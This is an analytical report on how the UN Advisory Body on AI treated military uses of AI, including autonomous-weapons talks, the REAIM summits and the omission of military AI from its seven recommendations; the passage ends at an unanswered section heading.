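# How the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI Treated Military Uses of AI

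## What was the Advisory Body, and where were military uses of AI already under negotiation?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023 to recommend how states should govern AI across borders. It published an interim report on 21 December 2023 and a final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", on 19 September 2024. In both reports, the members condemned the idea of machines deciding whom to kill, and in the final report they urged states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons. Yet none of their seven recommendations concerns military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces. States had already been discussing parts of that subject elsewhere, in one case for ten years. The Advisory Body's choice is hard to assess without knowing where those talks took place and how well they worked.

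### Members, task and deadlines

Guterres first proposed an advisory body in 2020, as part of a plan for digital cooperation, according to the members' report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024). He announced the group to the Security Council on 18 July 2023 and launched it in New York on 26 October. The members first met the next day, according to the launch press release, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023).

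The terms of reference provided for 38 members and a member secretary, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. Governments and the public sent in more than 2,000 nominations, and Guterres chose people from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Those listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) include the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI and the director of the AI centre at MGIMO, a university in Moscow. All members served in a personal capacity, so a minister on the Advisory Body did not speak for a government. Members did not have to agree with every line of the final text, which they described as a majority consensus.

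Guterres gave the Advisory Body three subjects at the launch: the international governance of AI, a shared understanding of its risks, and ways to use it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. In his remarks, which the UN press service published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he listed disinformation, discrimination, surveillance and fraud among the dangers but did not mention weapons.

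The Advisory Body had to deliver two reports on a tight timetable. The first, due by 31 December 2023, would give a high-level analysis of the options for governing AI. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations about a new international agency. Guterres wanted the results in time for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024, and for the talks on a Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology. The members wrote the interim report in under two months. They then consulted more than 2,000 people over five months and finished the final report in under three months. Three of the expert sessions they listed for 2024 were on peace and security, more than on any other subject.

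The Advisory Body's role was to advise, and neither of its reports is binding. It had a small secretariat and donor funding, and under its terms of reference it was to avoid duplicating existing forums. Only states can adopt a treaty or vote on a resolution. When the members discussed whether the world might one day need an AI agency with enforcement powers, they wrote that it would be up to member states to decide whether to open a formal process.

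### Autonomous weapons and the rest of military AI

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. UN documents often call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". For example, a drone might patrol a road, compare its camera images with a stored profile of a tank, and attack anything that matches, with no operator confirming the strike.

Military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons. In many of its uses, a person still makes the decision and the software shapes what that person knows. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes "decision support systems" for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. It cites a Guardian report of April 2024 that Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets.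 Such a system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon if an officer approves each attack, though its errors can be just as deadly. Armed forces can also use AI for tasks that don't involve force, such as logistics, maintenance, personnel management, and search and rescue. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined 18 military tasks in a report on AI beyond the use of force.

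The distinction matters because the UN's disarmament forums had dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons. Even a strict treaty on these weapons could leave a targeting system unregulated if a human makes the final decision.

### The expert group in Geneva

The oldest of these talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty that restricts particular weapons because they cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of governmental experts has led the work since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so in practice a single delegation can keep a sentence out of its report.

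The effect of that on a text is easiest to see in the group's 2023 session. Boulanin follows the session almost line by line in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, the corresponding chapter of SIPRI's 2024 yearbook. Most states favoured a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and limit all the others. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, circulated an ambitious draft along those lines.

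- Damico's draft characterised the weapons in terms close to the usual definition. China found the wording unclear and Russia thought the group had not discussed it enough, so it did not find consensus.
- Damico proposed that states must not use such weapons if nobody could anticipate and control their effects. Russia wanted the sentence deleted. The group settled on the statement that states must not use weapons that are incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Boulanin calls this "rather tautological", since such weapons are unlawful already.
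- Another passage would have required, where feasible, that the people responsible for a weapon be able to interrupt or disable it. The United States and the United Kingdom objected that existing law sets no such requirement. The final text affirms that "control" is needed, without the word "human" in front of it.
- Of the proposals on accountability and on reducing the risk of unintended attacks, only a reference to training operators survived.

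Boulanin still saw some progress, because the conclusions kept the spirit of the two-tier approach. But the group could not agree on its own next mandate, so the CCW's member states had to settle it in November 2023, a few weeks after the Advisory Body first met. They told the experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and gave them until 2026. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines had wanted the mandate to begin negotiations on a binding treaty, but the agreed text left open whether the instrument would be binding.

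The group met twice in 2024, for five days in March and five in August, under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. Most states accepted a working definition of autonomous weapons, but after more than a decade of talks the group as a whole still had not. Delegations disagreed over how to describe the human role in targeting and whether the definition should include the word "lethal". Pakistan, New Zealand and others wanted to allow the weapons only in places without civilians and only against objects, while Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom replied that what the law requires depends on the context. Palayer and Bruun found the mood constructive, which they attributed largely to states not having to agree on a report that year.

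In *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, an article for the Arms Control Association, Klare and Liang (2024) report that the August session agreed on very little and that many delegations favoured talks on a binding instrument in the General Assembly in response. Brazil's delegation warned against using the consensus rule as an excuse for delay.

### The 2026 deadline and resolution 78/241

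In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy brief of July 2023, Guterres recommended that states conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban those that no human controls or oversees and that armed forces cannot use lawfully under international humanitarian law, and it would regulate all others. He also recommended that states develop norms for military uses of AI in general through a multilateral process, but set no deadline.

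He had already raised both in the speech in which he announced the Advisory Body, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). So he presented three separate undertakings from the outset: an expert body on AI governance, a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a process for the rest of military AI. Boulanin notes that at the same meeting Russia questioned whether the Security Council should discuss the risks of AI at all, and named the CCW as the right forum for military uses of AI.

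On 5 October 2023, three weeks before he launched the Advisory Body, Guterres repeated the call with Mirjana Spoljaric, President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The ICRC published their appeal as *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave control by machine learning as an example. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long forces may use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They also proposed requiring human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. They had no power to start negotiations themselves, but they asked states to finish them by 2026.

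The states that had lost patience with the talks in Geneva turned to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. Austria put forward a draft resolution in October 2023, which eventually had 43 co-sponsors, according to *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out in UN Secretary-General report* (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 22 December, the day after the Advisory Body published its interim report, the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, India, Belarus and Mali voted against, according to *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2023).

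The majority was large partly because the resolution committed states to so little. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), states stressed the urgent need to address concerns about these weapons, "in particular" through the Geneva expert group. They asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others in a report and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year, but they did not open negotiations. Boulanin writes that the United States, the United Kingdom and France supported the resolution on condition that it named the expert group as the main forum. He nevertheless saw the resolution as insurance against failure in the CCW. The Assembly can decide by a two-thirds majority, and it can take up questions that fit badly into the CCW's mandate, such as proliferation and strategic stability.

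Guterres released the United Nations report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) on 6 August 2024. It summarises the views of about 73 states, several of which wrote jointly, and 33 other submissions, mainly from civil society organisations. In his conclusions, he renewed the call for a treaty by 2026 and described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that must not be crossed". Klare and Liang report that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 47 of the 58 state submissions as favouring some form of prohibition or regulation. By the same analysis, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were opposed or undecided. These countries include most of the largest military powers. States also disagreed about whether to keep the matter within the CCW or move it elsewhere.

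### The summits in The Hague and Seoul

For military AI beyond autonomous weapons, the UN had no process comparable to the expert group. The main talks took place at two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which individual governments organised outside the UN.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, together with South Korea. About 2,500 people attended, including representatives of 80 governments. A meeting of the Geneva experts usually draws around 200. The organisers wanted to discuss the whole range of military applications, and 57 of the governments endorsed a "call to action". Boulanin, who was there, records complaints that a small and mostly Western group had drafted the text and circulated it late, and that the organisers listed states as endorsers unless they opted out. India, Brazil and South Africa declined to endorse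 it. Observers also found the text weak because it avoided the subject of autonomous weapons and went no further than the principles on them that the CCW's member states had adopted in 2019. The United States used the occasion to present its own voluntary declaration on responsible military AI.

South Korea held the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, little more than a week before the Advisory Body published its final report. The summit produced a "Blueprint for Action", a list of 20 steps that explicitly address AI in decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. States also acknowledged principles such as human responsibility and appropriate human involvement. The Blueprint brought together much of what the Geneva group left out, but it is not binding. Klare and Liang count 61 signatories among some 90 participating countries. China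 attended but did not sign, and neither did India or Israel. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine.

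## What did the interim and final reports say about military AI?

The Advisory Body discussed military AI in scattered sentences in its interim report. In its final report, it put most of its views on the subject in Box 3, "AI and national and international security", which fills most of one page in a hundred-page report.

### Scattered passages in the interim report

The United Nations interim report states its firmest position in paragraph 29, which is part of a list of risks. The members saw credible evidence of growing battlefield use of AI-enabled systems with autonomous functions. They thought that states might already have entered another arms race, which could make the world less stable and change how readily governments resort to force. They called "autonomous targeting and harming of human beings by machines" a red line, meaning a use of AI that should be prohibited outright.

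That red line covers only attacks on people, so it does not address systems that only shoot down incoming missiles. It also leaves out decision support systems. The members noted a continuing debate about red lines for the "broader weaponization of AI" but did not take a side.

Elsewhere, the interim report lists military uses among many other dangers. The members thought compiling a complete list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand", so they drew up a table of who or what AI might harm. The table lists autonomous weapons twice, beside autonomous cars as a threat to individual life and safety, and beside disinformation as a threat to international and national security. Only one entry, "military and policing uses", covers military AI in general, and the members did not explain it.

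Two later paragraphs matter more because in them the members discussed what international institutions should do. They had identified seven "institutional functions", or jobs that some body or network of bodies would have to carry out. The sixth was to monitor risks and coordinate emergency responses. They justified it in paragraph 70 by writing that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications, can power lethal autonomous weapons, and that these could put international humanitarian law at risk. They also warned that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain and that AI tools increase the risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They concluded that the world needed a way to monitor and report such threats and respond to them quickly.

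The seventh function was compliance and accountability. In paragraph 73, the members would not rule out a need for legally binding global norms with enforcement. They mentioned that the CCW's member states were considering autonomous weapons, but did not comment on the progress of those talks. They wrote that the UN should not try to be the sole arbiter of AI governance, but that it has "unique legitimacy" to develop norms in fields such as international security. This statement gave readers of the interim report their best reason to expect a proposal on military AI in the final one.

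The members also estimated how long each job would take to set up. They allowed 24 to 36 months for a process for states and others to assess the need for treaties or non-binding agreements and negotiate them. Enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take more than 36 months.

The members left the matter open for consultation. In their published questions, they asked how assessments of AI's risks should relate to specific uses, "notably autonomous weapons systems". They also asked what should trigger a red line, possibly modelled on the ban on human cloning, and how to police it. An annex lists national security among eight subjects for closer study, although it is not among the examples in the main text.

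In its press release on the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) described the principles and functions but did not mention weapons or armed forces.

### Consultations and a survey in spring 2024

The members followed up on national security in three sessions on peace and security, held on 12 April, 29 April and 20 May 2024, but the results are hard to trace. In the United Nations final report, the boxes on children and on AI's effects on society present points that participants raised in similar sessions. Box 3 has no such attribution, so a reader cannot tell which of its points came from the invited experts and which from the members.

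Between 13 and 25 May 2024, the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy asked experts how concerned they were that various harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. It received 348 responses from people in 68 countries. The 14 harms listed included the intentional use of AI in armed conflict by states, with autonomous weapons as the example. This ranked second, with 75 per cent of respondents concerned or very concerned about it. Damage to information integrity, which includes disinformation, came first with 78 per cent, and inequality arising from control over AI came third with 74 per cent.

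Opinions differed by region. The table gives average concern on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). The Western group is a UN grouping that also includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Türkiye and the United States.

| Region of nationality | Respondents | State use of AI in armed conflict | Damage to information integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 67 | 4.45 | 4.23 |
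| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.43 | 4.03 |
| Western group | 175 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.93 | 4.13 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.69 | 3.85 |

Respondents from outside the Western group, taken together, were more concerned about armed conflict than about any other harm on the list, with an average of 4.20. It ranked third in the Western group. The high scores came from Africa and Latin America, while the average in Asia-Pacific was lower than in the Western group.

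These figures are a poor guide to what AI experts in general believe. The organisers drew their invitations from the networks of the envoy's office and the Advisory Body, including people who had attended the expert sessions, then added others to improve the regional balance. Two of the three sessions on peace and security took place before the survey opened, so specialists in these subjects may have been over-represented. The Eastern European average is based on 13 people. The organisers also grouped every military use of AI under one heading and did not ask respondents whether they wanted a treaty. The survey does show that the members had heard, from people they had chosen to ask, that military AI was among the most pressing concerns.

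In a footnote, the advisory body's members listed five subjects that are priorities in some regions but get little attention in the major AI initiatives: training data, access to computing power, capacity development, discrimination against marginalised groups, and the use of AI in armed conflict. They took this neglect as a sign that those regions had too little say. They made recommendations about the first three subjects, but not about armed conflict.

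### Box 3, point by point

Box 3 begins with the observation that many AI technologies are "re-purposable", a stronger term than dual-use. After a sentence on policing and border control, the members listed five dangers of military AI:

- new arms races
- a lower threshold for conflict
- a blurred line between war and peace
- the spread of the technology to non-state groups
- departures from long-established principles of international humanitarian law, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding unnecessary suffering.

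The rest of the box says what should happen. The wording varies in strength, and some points leave open who should act.

| Point in Box 3 | Wording | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI from automating decisions to kill | "should not" | Not specified |
| Refrain from military uses of AI that do not fully comply with international law | "should commit" | States |
| Follow up on the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | "urges" | Member states |
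| Identify red lines for unlawful uses | "considers it essential" | Not specified |
| Make weapons manufacturers carry out legal and technical reviews | "should require" | States |
| Develop reviews of the use of AI and of weapons, and share best practices | "should also develop" | States |
| Reach common understandings on testing and evaluation | "should develop" | States |
| Build capacity and exchange good practices | "should cooperate" | States |
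| Keep powerful AI systems from criminal and terrorist groups | "should set up" | States |
| Create advisory boards for independent scrutiny | "could" | Not specified |
| Consider ways to prevent misuse for military purposes | "should consider" | Industry and others |

The members rejected automated decisions to kill on both legal and moral grounds. Their objection was broader than the one many states made in Geneva, where the argument was mostly about what existing law requires. Making the machines more accurate would not remove the moral part of the objection.

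By contrast, the point about international law adds little because it only repeats an existing duty, like the wording in the Geneva group's 2023 text that Boulanin called tautological. The sentence is still useful in one respect, because it covers all military applications of AI in armed conflict, including targeting software that keeps a human in charge.

On the treaty, the members joined the call that Guterres and the President of the ICRC had made in October 2023. They wrote that 120 member states supported a new treaty, but gave no list or source. That would be about 62 per cent of the UN's membership, and fewer states than had voted for resolution 78/241. The members did not specify which forum should host the talks or whether the treaty should follow the joint call's two-tier approach.

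Their red line fits awkwardly with that call. In the interim report, it covered the targeting and harming of human beings. Box 3's example of an unlawful use, "relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously", does not mention people. Read literally, it would cover almost any autonomous weapon that relies on AI, including a system that selects and shoots down missiles, whereas a two-tier treaty would permit some of these weapons under restrictions. It is unclear whether the members thought such uses were already unlawful or wanted states to make them so. They may have meant the sentence as shorthand, but Box 3 contains no definition that a government could use.

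The proposals on legal reviews are more practical. The existing commitments the members had in mind include Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it. The members wanted governments to pass part of this work to manufacturers, for instance through contracts, so that lawyers and engineers could catch problems during design. They also wanted states to review how armed forces use AI. That matters because using the same image-recognition program could be lawful in one setting and reckless in another.

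The members proposed that states reach common understandings on "testing, evaluation, verification and validation", which check whether a system meets its specification and works for its intended purpose. Controls against criminal and terrorist groups would apply throughout a system's life, including when an armed force retires it. The advisory boards would provide independent advice and scrutiny throughout that time. The members did not say whether these boards should be national or international, or whether they would have access to classified systems.

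Box 3 therefore covers more than autonomous weapons, but only in general terms. The members named no specific weapon, conflict or country. They did not discuss decision support systems as such, although the report elsewhere lists "AI-assisted targeting" among threats to human dignity. They also did not discuss AI in the command of nuclear forces.

### The seven recommendations

The members did not use the verb "recommend" in Box 3. They used it mainly for seven numbered proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a capacity development network, a global fund, a framework for AI training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. They did not mention weapons, armed forces or armed conflict in any of the seven mandates.

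Several of the proposals could easily have covered military AI. The standards exchange would keep a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, but the members did not ask it to work on the military testing methods in Box 3. The capacity development network would train public officials, but the members did not mention those who review weapons. The scientific panel would report on AI's risks every year and could issue extra reports on new risks. Its mandate is broad enough to include military AI, but the members suggested only civilian fields for closer study, such as health, energy and agriculture. They also wanted the AI office to focus on civilian applications.

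Of the reports' proposals, the policy dialogue comes closest to addressing military AI. The advisory body's members listed international humanitarian law among its legal foundations. In a footnote, they added the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the principles on autonomous weapons adopted by the CCW's member states, and in another they suggested that the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs could contribute. The dialogue would be a place to exchange practices and discuss incidents that states chose to report, but it would not negotiate a treaty or check whether states had carried out their weapons reviews.

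In a box on open and closed AI models, the members recommended a process to work out what openness should mean and asked the proposed scientific panel to coordinate it. In Box 3, they gave none of the proposed bodies a comparable task.

The press release for the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), lists all seven recommendations but does not mention the treaty on autonomous weapons. The summary in the United Nations library catalogue also omits the treaty, so anyone who relied on either text would not know that the members had taken a position on it.

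### An agency for later

The members came closest to describing an institution for military AI in a section on what states might need in the future. They wrote that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, states might have to consider an international agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. It could monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security or cause grave breaches of international humanitarian law. It could also investigate reports of misuse, verify that states were meeting their obligations and promote peaceful uses of AI.

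Many of the precedents come from arms control. The members traced the limits on chemical weapons from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. They also discussed the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees that they will not turn it into weapons. They doubted that this bargain would transfer well to AI because weaponised AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is unlikely to be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

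The advisory body did not propose creating such an agency now. During the consultations, its members had concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with enforcement powers and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They suggested that the scientific panel could commission research on when an agency might become necessary.

The possible triggers the Advisory Body listed were AI that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The use of AI in war was not among them. An armed force could cross the Advisory Body's own red line by deploying a fully controllable, traceable weapon that selects human targets by itself, without meeting any of the three conditions.

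The report's timing for red lines also varies. In Box 3, the members considered it essential to identify them. In the section on the agency, they wrote that a global mechanism might "eventually" become essential to formalise red lines, if regulation had to be enforceable. They added in a footnote that red lines will work only if states everywhere accept them and someone monitors compliance. This partly answers the enforcement question the members had asked in December 2023, but it leaves the ban they wanted most without a body to monitor it.

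### What changed between the two reports

In the interim report, the members only noted that states were discussing autonomous weapons. The main additions in the final report, published in September 2024, were explicit support for a treaty by 2026 and recommendations to states for practical measures on reviews, testing and controls.

The final report omits the interim report's remark about growing battlefield use of AI, its warning that AI could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and its claim that the UN has "unique legitimacy" to develop norms on international security. In the interim report, that claim had supported a specific function, negotiating new norms and treaties. None of the institutions proposed in the final report would have that function.

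The measures in Box 3 depended on governments acting on their own or through other forums. States could discuss the treaty in the expert group in Geneva and the General Assembly, but the UN had no such forum for the other measures, and the members did not propose one.

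## Why did none of the seven recommendations cover military AI?

The advisory body did not explain in its final report why it left military AI out of its recommendations. It did note several factors that bear on the choice: the limits of its mandate, a preference for civilian work in the proposed AI office, a role for the UN's disarmament staff, and governments' reluctance to pay for a powerful new agency. These explain only part of the omission. Other explanations, such as resistance from the major military powers, are plausible but rest on inference.

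### The duty to avoid duplication

The Advisory Body's terms of reference, reprinted in an annex, say that it "shall avoid duplication with existing forums and processes" that deal with AI. It also had to work through existing platforms and UN entities, and to respect current UN structures and national, regional and industry prerogatives. The rule against duplication fits autonomous weapons well, since states were already discussing them in Geneva and in the General Assembly. Another forum might have given reluctant states one more reason to wait.

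However, the clause does not mention weapons, and the members did not think it barred them from fields where others were already working. By their own count, the main standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but the members still recommended a standards exchange. They also recommended a framework for AI training data, although several UN bodies were already working on parts of that subject. In both cases, they proposed to connect existing efforts, not replace them. They could have done the same for military AI without interfering in the treaty talks, for example by proposing a register of how states review new weapons.

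Recommendations on military AI beyond autonomous weapons would have duplicated little UN work, because states had no formal UN process for the subject. UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), published in the same month as the final report, describes a "dire and pressing need" for a neutral platform for states and others to discuss it. UNIDIR had a stake in the matter because it had launched a programme of such discussions with Microsoft in March 2024, as its researcher Yasmin Afina told a workshop in Riyadh, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WS #184 AI in Warfare* (2024).

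The members' method may explain more of this omission than the clause does, because a search that started from civilian initiatives was likely to produce civilian recommendations. They looked for gaps by examining seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, from the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, to a ministerial statement on AI safety from Seoul in May 2024. They found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven, and they designed their recommendations to close gaps of this kind. Their sample did not include the REAIM call to action. Their chart of UN documents relevant to AI listed only three items under peace and security, all older than the current debate, and left out the CCW.

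### A civilian office and a disarmament footnote

The members stated the scope most clearly in paragraph lxi of the executive summary, where they wrote of the proposed AI office: "The focus should be on civilian applications of AI." This limit applies to only one of the seven recommendations. Paragraph 186 of the main text repeats most of the surrounding passage but not this sentence, and the members gave no reason for the difference. The limit is also absent from the office's formal mandate, which is to advise the Secretary-General on "matters related to AI" and help the whole UN system respond.

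The advisory body's members planned a civilian role for the AI office. They suggested borrowing staff from bodies that work on telecommunications, education, human rights, trade and development, but did not name the Office for Disarmament Affairs, which supports states' disarmament work within the UN Secretariat. None of the possible first-year tasks they listed concerns armed forces. Since the AI office would support the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and the other new bodies, its priorities would probably have influenced theirs.

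The Office for Disarmament Affairs appears instead in a footnote on the policy dialogue, where the members listed UN bodies that "could be engaged to highlight opportunities and risks" and gave each a subject. UNESCO would cover ethics, for instance, and the Office for Disarmament Affairs would cover "regulating AI in military systems". The members were suggesting whom to involve in the dialogue, not handing military AI over to the disarmament staff, so they must have thought that military systems could come up there. The footnote supports the view that they had a division of labour within the UN in mind, but not the stronger claim that they wanted to keep military AI out of the new bodies altogether.

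The Advisory Body wrote little else about military uses in its chapters on the dialogue and on standards. It suggested that a meeting of governments, companies and civil society could debate stricter rules, including a ban on developing AI that nobody can control, but did not mention autonomous weapons as a candidate for such rules. In a box on safety standards, it listed national and international security among the risks to assess. It also cited its consultations on peace and security in a sentence about how AI could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals.

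### Little appetite for enforcement

The members also cited governments' reluctance to create a costly agency with enforcement powers. According to feedback on the interim report, states would have to accept treaty obligations before anyone could build institutions to enforce them. Some people the members consulted, however, asked for a body with "muscle and teeth".

This is a good reason not to propose a weapons inspectorate in 2024, but it does little to justify leaving military AI out of the inexpensive bodies that the members did propose. The scientific panel would not have needed inspections to study how officers use AI to choose targets, and the dialogue could have compared national rules on weapons reviews.

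The members also considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. They called global governance of every aspect of AI "impossible and undesirable", given states' diverging interests, and admitted hesitating between feasible and lofty proposals before deciding to make both. On military AI, they supported an ambitious treaty but did not propose even a modest institution.

### Explanations without direct evidence

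The most plausible inferred reason is resistance from the major military powers. Several of them opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and the Advisory Body needed states' agreement to create its panel and dialogue. A military mandate might have led some of them to refuse. The members wrote about "intense geopolitical competition" and international suspicion, but did not connect either with the scope of their recommendations. They were also not simply avoiding offence, since they urged states to conclude the treaty that some of those powers opposed.

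The General Assembly had set a precedent for excluding military AI in March 2024, when states unanimously adopted resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and limited it to systems in the "non-military domain". The distinction was therefore familiar in UN diplomacy, and it allowed states that disagreed about weapons to agree about non-military AI. The Advisory Body cited the resolution to support basing AI governance on human rights and as a sign that leading AI nations wanted to include more countries, but not as a reason for leaving out military uses.

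The members may also have disagreed. They reached a majority consensus and did not record who objected to what. Yet they agreed on Box 3, including the treaty, which suggests that any dispute was about the Advisory Body's role rather than whether military AI was dangerous.

Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. According to United Nations slides on its work, the group held more than 40 working group meetings within the year, in addition to the expert sessions. It also had time to estimate that building AI capacity in poorer countries would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year.

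Several members also had expertise in military AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, had earlier chaired the expert group in Geneva. Jimena Viveros was the Advisory Body's co-lead for peace and security, according to *Jimena Viveros*, a profile by ICRAC, a campaign group of scientists and scholars. She and another member, Yi Zeng, also served on a separate international commission on military AI, and a third member, Arisa Ema, sat on that commission's expert advisory group, according to GC REAIM's *Strategic Guidance Report* (2025).

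Two members spoke publicly about where military AI should be addressed. In an April 2024 Financial Times article, *Military is the missing word in AI safety discussions* (reposted by Today in the Markets), co-rapporteur Marietje Schaake criticised governments for setting up AI safety institutes that did not cover military uses. She wrote that the Advisory Body was one of several groups "well placed" to recommend banning risky military uses, so she evidently did not think its terms of reference ruled this out. She blamed Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel for the breakdown of talks on binding rules, but she was referring to the treaty negotiations, not the Advisory Body. In *AI and war*, a video commentary from around the same time, she also called for AI safety discussions to include binding rules on military uses.

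Viveros went further at the Riyadh workshop in December 2024, three months after the final report. "We cannot really divide by civilian, by military," she said of AI, according to Digital Watch. She said that soldiers, police, border guards, criminals and terrorists all use the same technology. She wanted a single binding framework with enforcement, and she welcomed the General Assembly's growing role in the debate on weapons.

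The two statements show that at least two members with senior roles wanted more than the group recommended. Neither explains how the members settled on their seven recommendations, or supports the idea that pressure from military powers, a split in the group or a lack of time decided the matter. The other co-rapporteur, Ian Bremmer, founded GZERO Media, whose *The UN unveils plan for AI* summarises the recommendations without discussing military uses.

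### One model in a hospital and an intelligence unit

The final report offers some support for Viveros's objection. In Box 3, the members called AI technologies "re-purposable". In paragraph 203, they considered the UN agencies for aviation and shipping as models for an AI agency and found the comparison imperfect, partly because civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart in transport but not in general-purpose AI. They did not discuss what this difficulty meant for an AI office with a civilian focus.

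Suppose a company sells the same language model to a hospital and to a defence ministry. The hospital uses it to summarise patients' records. An intelligence unit uses it to summarise intercepted messages and draw up a list of suspected fighters, and an officer approves each attack. The model sometimes merges information about two people with similar names. Because of this error, a patient may get the wrong drug, or the wrong person may end up on the list.

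Sales of this kind are realistic. Guyer reports in *Why Big Tech’s push into military AI matters* that OpenAI won a $200 million Pentagon contract to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". The table shows which international bodies could have examined the model if states had adopted the Advisory Body's proposals in September 2024 and changed nothing else.

| Question about the model | International body |
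|---|---|
| Is it safe enough for patients' records? | The World Health Organization, through its guidance on AI in health, and the standards exchange |
| How often does it make errors of this type in general? | The scientific panel |
| May a weapon attack people on the list without an officer's approval? | The expert group in Geneva |
| Do officers approve names on the list too readily? | None with a clear mandate |
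| Does a flaw that doctors discover also affect the list? | None with a clear mandate |

The Geneva group's mandate, as SIPRI quotes it, is to consider measures on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The group would have had no clear authority over the intelligence unit, because an officer makes the final decision. The defence ministry might carry out its own legal review, but no UN body would see the result.

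One side might also never learn of the flaw. A hospital might report it to a health regulator who has no contact with the armed forces. If the intelligence unit found it first, the ministry would probably keep it secret. States could share serious incidents in the proposed policy dialogue, but only voluntarily, and only those that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity, which a few mixed-up patient records are unlikely to do.

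A defender of the Advisory Body could reply that none of this requires a single forum. Regulators often divide their work by use even where the technology is the same. Different uses also need different experts, since doctors and health officials know how to judge the risk to a patient and military lawyers know how to judge whether an attack is lawful. Many facts about targeting are secret. A combined forum might also let disputes about weapons delay cooperation on health. The specialists Palayer and Bruun make a similar division in their SIPRI chapter, treating military AI separately from the dangers that civilian AI poses to international security.

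The reply is reasonable, but it holds only if each important use has a competent forum and the forums have some way to share what they learn. When the final report came out, states had not yet begun using the General Assembly to discuss AI that helps officers choose targets. They later submitted their views for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), and in June 2026 they met in Geneva for an informal exchange that covered targeting (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026).

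Sharing what each side learns is harder to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency has reason to follow both the peaceful and the military side of nuclear technology because it deals with both. For AI, the members offered the footnote on the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the AI office's general duty to coordinate with the rest of the UN. The hospital's regulators could have used either to warn officials who deal with military AI, but the members did not give anyone the job of passing on such warnings.

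## How was the choice judged, and what came of the forums it relied on?

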